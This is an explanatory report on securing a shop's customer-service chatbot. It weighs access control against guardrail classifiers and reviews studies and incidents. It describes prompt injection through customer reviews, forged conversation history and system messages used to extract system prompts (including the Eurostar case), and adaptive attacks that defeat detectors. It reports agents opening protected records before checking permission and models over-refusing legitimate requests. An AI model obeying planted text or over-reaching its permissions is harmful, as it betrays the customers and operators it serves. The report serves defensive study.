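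Schneier's view is stronger for people who have lost both their password and access to their mailbox. A strict comparison would lock them out permanently, so the company has to accept other evidence. MacRumors reported that Meta appeared to treat a familiar location as a sign of ownership and sometimes asked for a selfie, and that attackers got past both checks. No simple rule in code can determine whether a selfie is genuine. A chatbot that could decide such cases would have too much authority even if all the surrounding code were correct.

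Both criticisms therefore hold. The missing comparison let strangers in, and because of the assistant's authority, that flaw alone was enough to give them access to an account without two-factor authentication. Meta has said that it will fix the check before relaunching the tool and that it is reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms. Neither measure changes what the assistant is allowed to do.

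### What a claim in the chat proves

Suppose a visitor who hasn't signed in types that she is Dana, account 4471, and asks where her order is. Anyone could have typed that, just as anyone could claim to be a store manager or say that a colleague has already approved the request. The role label "user" shows only that the text came in through the chat, and the model has no other information about who typed it.

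Call centers verify customers by asking for details that a stranger is unlikely to know, such as a postcode and an order number. A chatbot can collect the same details, but ordinary code should compare them with the customer's record, limit the number of attempts and store the result in the session. If the software instead noted in the prompt that the customer was verified, and the tools relied on that note, a planted comment with the same words could also make the tools treat the customer as verified.

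Even when an assistant checks a verification code, the code is evidence of account ownership only if it was sent to an address or phone number that the company already had on file. In one of the Instagram videos, according to a news report that Schneier quotes, the assistant sent a code to an email address the hacker had supplied, and the hacker gave the code back. This showed only that the hacker had access to that address.

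The same caution applies to the software around the model. Baig and colleagues configured their server to discard any identity claimed in a request unless it came in a token that the sign-in system had signed. Otherwise, anyone able to bypass the chatbot and send requests directly to the server could claim to be someone else.

### Permissions in search

Search can put text into the prompt before the model makes any tool call, so a check on tool calls doesn't cover it. The retailer's help pages are public and need no protection, but the team might also add past complaints to the index so that the chatbot can learn from earlier cases. The search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the message, so when Dana writes about a cracked kettle, the best match may be her neighbor's complaint about the same problem, with his address in it. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested a system shared by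 several tenants and found that search without a permission filter leaked other tenants' data in 98–100% of probes.

A common design fetches the best matches and then drops those the user may not see, but it can still expose restricted text. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting such systems, cites an experiment in which this happened in 86.1% of queries. The replies may not have revealed the text that often, because the survey groups the experiment with others that measured whether a system retrieved or used restricted documents. Any component that runs between the search and the filter, such as a second model that reorders the results, processes restricted text before the filter removes it. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* summarizes the lesson of that experiment as a rule that authorization must come before any component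 trained on data.

Filtering after the search can also leak information about hidden passages through the results that remain. If a search normally returns ten passages and a user gets seven, she can infer that three hidden ones matched her words, and by varying the words she can learn something about what they contain. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) examines two database systems that filter this way and concludes that the design is inherently brittle. Its attacks work best for someone who can send any query directly to the database. It is an open question whether they would work through an application that allows only a few fixed kinds of query. Giving each tenant a separate index closes the leak completely, but the operator then has to run many indexes.

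Checks inside the database do much better. In an experiment that Liu and colleagues report, these checks reduced leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Filters that have to infer permissions from the text are less reliable. An AI filter that judged access by role scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly worse than a simple fixed filter, which scored 0.93 to 0.94. Another filter, for confidential company documents, caught only about 74% of what it should have when users didn't mention the project by name.

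Even a good filter depends on accurate permission labels. In another of the studies, defenses remained vulnerable when 5–10% of the documents were mislabeled. If someone at the retailer marked a folder of complaints as public, the database would apply that label as designed and show the complaints to everyone.

The survey also gives a reason for caution about all such results, since 92% of its 118 papers report that their own defense improved protection, and the authors almost always tested it themselves. But the case for filtering in the database doesn't rest on those scores alone, because a database that applies correct permissions before it returns anything gives the chatbot no restricted text to leak.

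### Can the model apply the rules itself?

If a model could apply access rules reliably, the retailer might leave them in the system prompt after all. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this. The study used two large collections of questions about databases and gave each database four user roles, ranging from full access to almost none. The model received a question, the user's role and the access policy, and had to write a database query if the role allowed one and refuse otherwise.

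The researchers scored the refusals with F1, a measure that equals 1 when a model makes no errors and falls when it refuses too much or too little. On the easier collection, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80 when it made the decision in one step and 0.88 when one copy of the model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy. On the harder collection, this two-step version scored 0.90 with short policies but 0.69 with long ones. Training a smaller model on the task raised its score to 0.93 on the easier collection, but it scored only 0.66 on the harder one, which it was not trained on.

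The researchers scored the models against correct answers generated by ordinary code, which compared the tables and columns in each query with the role's permissions. When the rules are that explicit, a program can already make the decision without error, so there is little reason to use a model.

Those models are now old, but current ones also make mistakes when the rules are less explicit. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) tested AI agents in pairs of simulated companies. An agent received the same request in both companies, but a fact it had to look up made the request permitted in one and forbidden in the other. To pass, the agent had to complete the work in the company that permitted it and do no harm in the other. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the pairs.

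In 78.3% of the violations, the agent opened a protected record before finding out whether it was allowed to. For example, an agent handling an invoice might open the recipient's confidential bank details while still looking up the payment policy, and then correctly refuse to pay. Only 9.3% of the violations were wrong decisions by an agent that had gathered enough evidence. The two versions of Google's Gemini 4 opened records too early in about a third of the forbidden cases, while the two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 rarely did so but refused between 32% and 45% of legitimate requests.

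These scores are probably lower than an operator would see with everyday requests, because Zhao and Lin used trial runs to select tasks and make the set harder. In a separate test on 12 tasks, telling the agents which checks to perform raised four models' success rates from 31–86% to 97–100%. So the models could apply a rule once told it was relevant. But an operator who can list the necessary checks can usually program them as well.

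Some rules are hard to program because they require interpretation. A model's judgment may be useful, for example, in deciding whether a customer's letter gives her sister permission to discuss an order. *Permit* (2026) also points out that filtering by document or field gives little assurance about how a model uses the information that passes the filter. It proposes building permissions into the process by which the model generates text, alongside conventional access rules. Zhao and Lin likewise treat a model's judgment as one layer of defense, not a substitute for technical enforcement.

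### What premise 1 requires

Premise 1, read strictly, holds only if ordinary code makes every access decision; a login page and a well-written system prompt are not enough. The retailer's code must take the user's identity from the session or a signed token, never from the conversation or an argument that the model supplies. It must check the current permissions of the person in the chat, not those of a service account. The check must cover every tool and every search, and run before any restricted text reaches the model.

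The retailer doesn't meet that standard yet. Its lookup code compares account numbers, but its payment code checks only that a refund is no more than $50. If the model produced a refund call for the neighbor's order, the lookup check would never run and the payment would go through. A programmer could fix this in an afternoon by adding the same comparison to the payment code. It would be safer to have the order database handle both refunds and lookups under the customer's own permissions.

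A visitor who hasn't signed in has no orders to see, so the software should not give the model the order tools in that conversation. If the retailer later adds password resets to the chatbot, it will face Meta's problem, and the code that handles resets should send links only to addresses already on file.

With those repairs, premise 1 would hold for the retailer's records and refunds, even if an attacker controlled everything the model produced. But the checks would not protect Dana if a stranger's comment led the chatbot to misuse her permissions. The chatbot would be acting in her name and doing only what she is allowed to do, so every check would correctly pass.

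## How guardrail classifiers decide and what they miss in ordinary use

The guardrail is the only one of the retailer's two controls that checks what a stranger's comment says. Premise 2 is that guardrails recognize the text they should stop. That premise is most likely to fail against attackers who adapt, but a guardrail can also make mistakes in ordinary use, when nearly everyone in the chat wants help with a kettle.

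### Four kinds of guardrail

The simplest kind of guardrail classifier checks text against a list of banned words or a pattern. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) uses patterns in GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from the government's published guidance. According to GDS's *DSIT*, a public record from October 2025, ordinary code scans each question for anything shaped like a phone number, an email address or a payment card number, and rejects the question if it finds one. The check takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. But it counts any run of 16 digits as a card number, so a long parcel number could trigger it, and it would miss an email address spelled out in words.

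A fine-tuned classifier is a model that developers have trained further on labeled examples until it can sort new text the same way. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small one with 0.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model takes the text and a list of possible labels, which include "safe", "unsafe", 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak methods, and scores every label in one pass. In the standard setup, a fixed rule then marks the message as unsafe if "unsafe" outscores "safe" or if any category of harm scores at least 0.5.

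An operator can also use an LLM as the judge. Some judges are purpose-built models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, whose first output token is "safe" or "unsafe", as *TWGuard* (2026) explains. Others are general-purpose models that follow a list of rules in the prompt, which the operator can change by editing a sentence. LLM judges are slower, however. In Zaratiana and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter judge called Qwen3Guard took 426 milliseconds on a short text, while GLiGuard took 26. A judge also reads the suspect text in the same stream as its own rules, so instructions in that text can manipulate it just as they can manipulate the chatbot it protects.

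The fourth kind works on the chatbot's own model. As a model processes a message, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, used example prompts to find, for every layer, the direction in these numbers that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. For a new message, they calculate at each layer *l*:

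*p*(*l*) = cos(*h*(*l*), *v*(*l*))

Here *h*(*l*) is the layer's activations at the last token and *v*(*l*) is the "harmful" direction. The value lies between −1 and 1. It tended to climb steadily from layer to layer for harmful prompts, and stayed flat or wavered for harmless ones. Their detector, HERALD, reduces these values to seven features, such as the final value and how steadily it rose, and a tiny classifier turns the features into a score. This adds almost no computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a model over the internet is unlikely to have.

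### The checks in GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat uses pattern checks and LLM judges. After the pattern check, an LLM passes or fails the question depending on whether it looks like a jailbreak attempt, according to the team's technical documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. A further step, called question routing, sorts questions into types such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

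The model then writes an answer from GOV.UK pages, and another LLM call checks it against numbered rules on what to exclude, including personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. This second call returns "False" if the answer is fine, or "True" with the numbers of the rules it broke, and users see only answers that pass.

*Output guardrails* (2024), the team's record of a design decision, explains the design of this check. Testers had exposed problems that the team did not think it could solve by rewording the system prompt. Using one LLM call per rule would have made the process more transparent, but it would have cost more and taken longer. The team chose a single call for all the rules, partly to meet the deadline for its pilot, although the complex prompt made errors more likely. It planned to pay particular attention to false positives, because they would restrict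 the service, and considered some misses acceptable in a closed pilot.

The output check reads finished answers, so users see nothing until the whole answer is ready. Test participants liked seeing answers as the model wrote them, but the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) notes that this would require redesigning some of the guardrails.

The same post reports on two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,500 questions. GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts and says the guardrails prevented all of them. This is encouraging, but the count would miss any jailbreak that got past both the guardrails and the staff who reviewed the logs.

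The Government Digital Service (GDS) acknowledges that its chatbot's guardrails are imperfect. Before the first pilot, it reported in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that its own testers had jailbroken the chatbot. In its 2025 record, GDS said that two later security assessments found the chatbot resilient overall but could not guarantee that every jailbreak attempt would fail.

### Training data, scores and thresholds

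A trained guardrail learns what to block from labeled examples, so it reflects the labeler's idea of what is harmful. GLiGuard's developers used a public collection of prompts and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 add labels for the categories of harm and the jailbreak methods. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, argue that such collections each cover only some of the risks and define their categories inconsistently. They built a test of 32,460 human-labeled samples in 15 categories and found that guardrails meant to cover every threat perform worse because different threats need different boundaries between safe and unsafe.

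The boundary also depends on the setting. The retailer's customers write about boning knives, burns and drain cleaner. If a guard was trained on general conversations, those words may have appeared mostly in questions about hurting someone.

Most guards produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the software blocks the text. Suppose the guard gives Dana's complaint 0.08 and the stranger's comment 0.71. A threshold of 0.5 would block only the comment, 0.05 would block the complaint too, and 0.8 would let both through. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but produces more false positives. An LLM judge hides this choice because it outputs a word instead of a score, but *TWGuard* recovers a score from the probability that the model assigned to that word.

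GLiGuard's developers found the same trade-off when they changed the rule that combines its scores. Using only the "safe" and "unsafe" labels, GLiGuard had an F1 score of 93.4 out of 100 on a test of unambiguous dangers and 73.0 on an OpenAI moderation test with more borderline messages. When any harm category or jailbreak method could also trigger a block, the first score rose to 98.7 and the second fell to 66.9.

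Guards on the market strike this balance very differently. *TRACE* (2026) compared the precision and recall of 18 of them. Recall is the share of harmful text that a guard flags, and precision is the share of flagged text that is actually harmful. Google's ShieldGemma models had much higher recall than precision, while Llama Guard 3 and 4 had much higher precision than recall. Two shops could therefore both truthfully claim to have a guardrail, even if one turned away many honest customers and the other let many harmful messages through.

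Sometimes no threshold blocks enough attacks without also blocking too many harmless messages. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes a guard's ability to rank attacks above harmless messages from its ability to block attacks without blocking too many customers. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes a fine-tuned detector that ranked injections above harmless text almost perfectly, scoring 0.9985 out of 1. Yet on a set of difficult harmless texts, no threshold brought its false positive rate down to 5% while still catching at least half of the attacks. The lowest rate it reached was 15.5%, even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold.

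### Benchmark results in 2026

Zaratiana and colleagues compared GLiGuard with six larger guards on nine public tests, five of users' messages and four of models' replies. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Guard | Parameters (billions) | Users' messages, average | Models' replies, average | OpenAI's moderation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 | 89.4 | 69.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 68.8 |
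| WildGuard | 7 | 88.0 | 82.4 | 72.1 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 | 87.7 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| NemoGuard | 8 | 84.6 | 75.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 73.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 69.6 | 66.5 | 80.5 |

Size does not predict accuracy, since ShieldGemma, the largest guard, has the lowest averages. The ranking also depends on the test. ShieldGemma is second on OpenAI's test, and PolyGuard-Qwen is first on users' messages but second to last on replies. An operator who wanted the best check on both messages and replies might need two products.

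Other results from 2026 are similar. *RealGuard* (2026) reports an average of 84.9 for its own guard, just ahead of Qwen3Guard at 84.5. HERALD averaged 89.3 across eight tests with its best underlying model and reached 98.4 on a set of jailbreaks, but only 73.1 on OpenAI's moderation test. These guards are clearly useful, and premise 2 holds on its weak reading for text like that in the tests. It fails on the strict reading because they all make mistakes even when nobody is trying to evade them.

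It is less certain how much of this carries over to unfamiliar text. Developers usually test their own guards on public data that may resemble the training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guards' accuracy on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, fell from 91% to 34%, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.3 percentage points. The new set was small, but a 57-point drop is too large to attribute to chance. It suggests that Qwen3Guard's public score was partly due to training on similar prompts, which an operator could not have known from the score alone.

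### When attacks are rare

Benchmarks typically contain a large share of harmful text. A shop's traffic doesn't, and this changes what an alarm means.

Suppose the retailer's chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 200 are attacks. Its guardrail catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages (its false positive rate). It stops 190 attacks and misses 10, but it also blocks 998 of the 99,800 harmless messages. Only 190 of the 1,188 blocked messages, or about 16%, are attacks.

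In general, if a share *π* of messages are attacks, the guardrail catches a share *r* of them and its false positive rate is *f*, then:

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

When *π* is small, the false positive rate matters far more to precision than the catch rate does. If the retailer's guardrail caught every attack, precision would rise only from 16% to 17%. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1%, precision would rise to 66%.

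The detector with near-perfect ranking in *PIDS-Bench* has the same problem. When one message in ten was an injection, 89% of its alarms were real. At one in a thousand, which the researchers consider realistic, 7% were real, or about 13 false alarms for every real one.

Attacks can be more common than in the retailer's example. The 508 attempts on GOV.UK Chat were 1.9% of the questions, nearly ten times the retailer's share. At that rate, about 65% of the retailer's alarms would be real attacks. But a kitchen shop's chatbot may attract fewer people who want to test it than the pilots of a new government AI did.

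A detector's precision depends on the kind of harmless messages it receives as well as on how common attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors that monitor AI agents for signs that someone has taken control of them. When attacks made up 2% of cases, one detector's precision was 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all of a harder kind. With a mixture of the two, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. The retailer can therefore learn little from a vendor's precision figure unless the vendor's harmless examples resemble the retailer's own traffic.

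A guardrail with a precision of 16% can still be useful, since this one stopped 190 of 200 attacks. How much harm the 998 mistakes do depends on what the software does after an alarm. If it passes the customer to staff, the retailer can probably tolerate handling 1% of conversations that way. If it closes the customer's account, most of the people it punishes will be innocent. *TWGuard* reports that in the research team's own deployment, false positives noticeably worsened users' experience and raised maintenance costs. Such problems give a team a reason to raise the threshold, which lets more attacks through.

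### Text the guardrail never receives

All these figures depend on the guardrail receiving the same text as the model, but a guardrail can catch only what the software sends it. For example, the retailer's guardrail doesn't screen the order records that the lookup tool returns, and those records may include a customer's delivery note. A guardrail that checks only the latest message also misses an attack spread over several harmless-looking turns.

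Screening everything, the obvious remedy, creates more chances for false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured how often detectors flagged harmless output from tools. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 0.5% of web pages but 30.1% of tool outputs in one simulated workplace. The outputs it flagged contained no instructions, and a typical one confirmed a password change. Because a task usually involves several tool calls, these false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of tasks.

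Another detector, Wolf Defender, flagged 0.9% of the same outputs and would have stopped 3.1% of tasks. Screening tool output is therefore practical with the right detector, if it also catches attacks. But the researchers found that a low false positive rate on ordinary text doesn't predict a low one on tool output, so the retailer would have to test the detector on its own order records.

### Forged conversations in chatbot plugins

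Even after a guardrail has checked a message, the model may later receive a different version of it. The model receives the whole conversation again on every turn, so something has to store the conversation. If the retailer's server does, a visitor can only add messages, but if the visitor's browser does, the visitor can rewrite anything either side has written.

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, looked for this problem in 17 chatbot plugins, which let people with little technical knowledge add an LLM chatbot to a website. They found the plugins on 10,417 websites in a web archive from August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025. The sites included universities, local governments and international airports. They left out more expensive platforms such as Zendesk, which they thought were less prone to these flaws.

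Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 of the websites, had the browser send back some or all of the conversation and never checked that it was genuine. A visitor could forge earlier replies from the chatbot and, in seven of the eight, system messages as well. None of the eight showed these forgeries in the dashboard that website owners use to review conversations.

The researchers tried to get chatbots to reveal their system prompts on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. When they just asked for the prompt, the chatbot revealed it on 1% of the sites. When they added a forged chatbot reply to the conversation, it did so on 55%, and with a forged system message, on 56%. Most of the prompts were slight variations on standard templates and contained nothing sensitive.

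To measure more serious effects, they built a copy of an online shop's chatbot and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Forged history made unintended behavior three to eight times easier to elicit. When they tried to make the sales chatbot write code, forged messages worked in 25–100% of attempts, depending on the setup, compared with 0–25% for ordinary messages. A system prompt that specifically banned coding stopped every ordinary attempt but only some of the forged ones.

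Stricter prompts gave little protection when the researchers tried to make the chatbot misuse a tool by posting an outsider's link in a company-wide Slack channel. On the three Google models, even ordinary messages worked every time. All 11 models tested are now old, and current ones may resist better. But when a plugin accepts forged system messages, a model has little basis for telling them apart from the owner's real instructions, because both carry the same label.

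Kaya and colleagues also studied text written by outsiders. Fifteen of the plugins can copy a website's visible text into the chatbot's knowledge base without separating the owner's product descriptions from customers' reviews. The researchers picked 100 online shops at random from those using the most popular plugin. Thirty-six displayed reviews or comments on their product pages, and in 13 of those, the chatbot could repeat details from them. The researchers planted nothing on these sites, so this shows only that an indirect injection could reach the chatbot. They think 13% of shops is an underestimate, partly because some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

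Seven plugins made this worse by inserting the copied text as a system message, which gives a stranger's review the same label as the owner's instructions. In tests on five OpenAI models with a permissive system prompt, an instruction planted in the shop's content worked in 38% of attempts when it arrived in a separate system message, and in 8% when the software labeled it as tool output.

The makers of the most popular plugin fixed the forged-history flaw after the researchers reported it. The second most popular plugin remained vulnerable but began to log a warning. The study measured how well the models resisted the attacks and did not test separate guardrails. Still, a guardrail that read only the visitor's newest message would have received neither the forged history nor the reviews.

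### The Eurostar chatbot

*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes how Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners got around the guardrail on the train operator Eurostar's website chatbot. The visitor's browser sent the whole conversation to the server on every turn. A message that passed the guardrail could receive a cryptographic signature, which lets a server confirm later that it approved exactly that text. But the server checked the signature only on the latest message. Donald altered the earlier messages and sent a harmless new one, and the model accepted the altered text as part of the conversation.

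He then got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model. He also found that the browser would run code in the chatbot's replies and that the server accepted made-up conversation numbers. Willing reports that Eurostar fixed the flaws before Pen Test Partners published them, but SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) quotes Donald saying he was unsure whether Eurostar had fixed them all.

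The guardrail may have made no mistakes. Even a classifier with perfect scores on every benchmark would have approved Donald's latest message, because the message was harmless. The system lacked a deterministic check that the model received only text the guardrail had approved. The server could have provided one by verifying every signature, or by keeping its own copy of the conversation and ignoring the browser's.

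### Whether a bypass matters when nothing lies behind it

Donald did not obtain anyone's personal data. A Eurostar spokesperson says in City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a login protected all customer data.

For that reason, D'Angelo, who works on the security-testing tool Promptfoo, argued on his website, mldangelo, that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities. In his view, a vulnerability exists only if someone crosses a security boundary and harm results. If a public help chatbot has no tools and no private data, getting past its guardrail only lets a visitor steer the model with different text, which is how any LLM behaves. He was no more worried about the system prompt, since Anthropic publishes the ones for its consumer apps. He would have called it a vulnerability if Donald had read another customer's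 chats, changed a booking or issued a refund. The only clear security bug he saw was unsafe handling of code in replies, which he rated low severity as demonstrated.

Pen Test Partners had largely anticipated this objection. As D'Angelo acknowledges, its original post said the issues "weren't desperately serious". Donald was concerned about what would happen once the chatbot could handle personal data or account details.

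D'Angelo is right about the chatbot as it was. His definition leaves out some kinds of exposure, because a chatbot can give harmful advice or run up a bill without anyone crossing a security boundary. But a visitor who forges his own conversation is usually the only one who sees the reply, so little of that harm reaches anyone else.

Donald is right that the danger could grow without any change to the guardrail. If Eurostar had later connected the chatbot to its booking system, the programmers working on that connection might have had no reason to look again at how the server checked messages. Visitors could then have used an old flaw that nobody had considered urgent to steer a model that had tools.

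How serious that would be depends on access control. If the booking tool applied the passenger's own permissions, someone who forged the conversation could reach only his own bookings, and the guardrail failure would be a nuisance. If the tool used a service account that could read every booking, the same failure could cause a data breach.

Even with sound access control, a planted comment that the guardrail misses could make the chatbot use Dana's own permissions to harm her. The retailer could reduce that risk by setting a much lower threshold for flagging comments than for flagging customers' own messages. Wrongly flagging a comment does very little harm, because the software can leave it out of the prompt and answer Dana from the rest of the help page. But if the guardrail wrongly blocks Dana's message, she can't get her refund through the chatbot.

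## Whether guardrails hold against attackers who adapt

Suppose the retailer's guardrail flags the stranger's comment and the software leaves it out of the prompt. The stranger can post a reworded comment, then ask the chatbot about damaged goods and judge from the answer whether the new comment reached the model. If it didn't, she can try again. She is an adaptive attacker, someone who studies a defense and changes the attack until it works. The argument for the two controls holds only if guardrails stop her too, alone (premise 2) or in combination with other layers (premise 3).

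### Why a fixed test set measures the wrong thing

A guardrail's score on a fixed test set is an average over attacks that people wrote beforehand, usually with other systems in mind. An adaptive attacker needs only one message that works, and she can keep trying when the guardrail catches one. A guardrail that stops 98% of a test set may be little obstacle to her if the other 2% share a style she can imitate, or if the set leaves out some style of attack.

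*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that many developers build their defenses from published attacks and expect those defenses to stop new ones. In most uses of machine learning, a model that works only on the examples it learned from is still partly useful, but in security it may be useless because attackers have every reason to try something new. The researchers warn that the defenses with the best scores on public test sets are often the easiest to break with new attacks.

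Image recognition researchers had the same experience earlier. They published many defenses against slightly altered images, but variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models are even harder to defend. Image studies usually let the attacker change each pixel only slightly, so defenders knew the range of attacks they had to withstand, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can write anything.

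It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a chatbot has worked. Researchers often ask another LLM to judge whether a reply is harmful, but Rando and colleagues point out that an attack may fool the judge too. A defense that contains a filter similar to the judge can then get a near-perfect score without being effective. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful goals. Five judge models re-examined every apparent success, and at least four had to agree for it to count. Most of the automated attacks failed, but some produced harmful replies.

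Even a careful test can only fail to break a defense. Whether a filter could ever be complete is a question for theory.

### Twelve defenses and more than 500 attackers

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released the paper in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

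The researchers' attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how close it came to working, and uses the best attempts to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. Gradient methods use a model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording would help most. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for text that comes closer to working. In the search method, one LLM rewrites promising earlier attempts and another grades the results from 1 to 10. In the fourth method, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking the defended systems. For each defense, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

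Eight of the defenses relied on something other than a stand-alone detector. Two of them mark or repeat parts of the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but the search succeeded more than 95%. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed in every case.

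The other four were guardrails of the kind the retailer might buy, including Google's Model Armor. The researchers tested them in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent carries out tasks with tools while planted text tries to redirect it. The table shows the results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The adaptive success rate is the share of test cases in which the search found at least one working text within 800 tries. The median covers only those cases.

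| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

These results refute premise 2 on its strict reading. They also count against the weak reading, because they compare attacks with and without each detector. PromptGuard raised the attacker's median number of tries from 13 to 21 and stopped the search in only 6% of cases. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in place of Gemini, the search succeeded 75% of the time with or without PromptGuard. PIGuard did protect the agent, but the agent then completed barely half as many of its ordinary tasks, which is too few for a shop's chatbot.

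GPT-5 Mini also shows how misleading a fixed attack can be. With no detector at all, the fixed attack never worked on it.

The detectors missed so much because many of the successful texts resembled routine office procedures and did not openly tell the model to ignore its instructions. A detector that caught them would also have flagged many genuine procedures.

People did better than the software. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the competition and the search covered, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, since up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

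### What favored the attackers

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers advantages. After every try, the search received the detector's confidence score as well as its decision, and the score showed whether a change of wording had helped even when the detector still blocked the text. The competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Attackers could also make more tries than a website would allow. The models are now old.

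An attacker on the retailer's website would see only the reply or the refusal, which would slow her down, but she might be able to practice elsewhere. Anyone can download PromptGuard and run it, or subscribe to a commercial guardrail and see its scores. Knowing the defense helps but isn't essential. Against MELON, which runs the model a second time with a different request and compares the tool calls, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defense and 95% with full knowledge.

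The researchers still consider detectors "a useful—but limited—component of a broader defense strategy," because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Most attacks on the retailer may well be unsophisticated. A bored visitor who pastes in a jailbreak from a forum, for example, is sending the kind of text that fixed test sets contain.

### A small chance, repeated

Success rates for single submissions in the competition were often low. When participants attacked GPT-5 Mini behind PromptGuard, about 1% of their submissions worked. If each try independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 200 tries works is about 87%. A team that tested each attack once would report that its guardrail stops 99% of them, even though a patient attacker would probably get in the same day.

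Test results for Claude Opus 4.6 depart from this arithmetic. VentureBeat reports them from the model's system card, the developer's published account of its tests. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one success in 200 would have been practically certain, but the measured figure was 78.6%. Presumably some attacks worked almost at once and others hardly ever did, so repetition helped less than the formula predicts.

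Safeguards lowered the attacker's success rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%, still more than half. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards, so what the chatbot could do mattered more than whether it had a guardrail.

An attacker can also learn between tries. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li had one LLM attack another over up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered every earlier response, while the defender treated each attempt as a new conversation, as a public chatbot does when a visitor opens a fresh chat. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 11.1% against GPT-5.4 and up to 19.0% overall.

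Some of that rise would occur even if attackers learned nothing between attempts. An attack with a 1% chance of success has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts, so these figures don't separate the effect of adaptation from that of repeated attempts. Operators are exposed to both, and a one-round test would have missed both.

Models with similar averages on the benchmark also had different weaknesses. In one of its 21 scenarios, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. Using three different LLMs as attackers uncovered up to 2.4 times more distinct successful attacks than using the best one alone. A public chatbot faces many attackers with different habits, so a test by a single attacker, human or automated, will probably underestimate its exposure.

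### The same attacks on different guardrails

Choosing a sturdier guardrail may not solve the retailer's problem. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (October 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues sent the same attacks to five general-purpose LLMs acting as judges, to Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, and to Jev, a commercial judge that returns only probabilities. No design was the most robust on every task.

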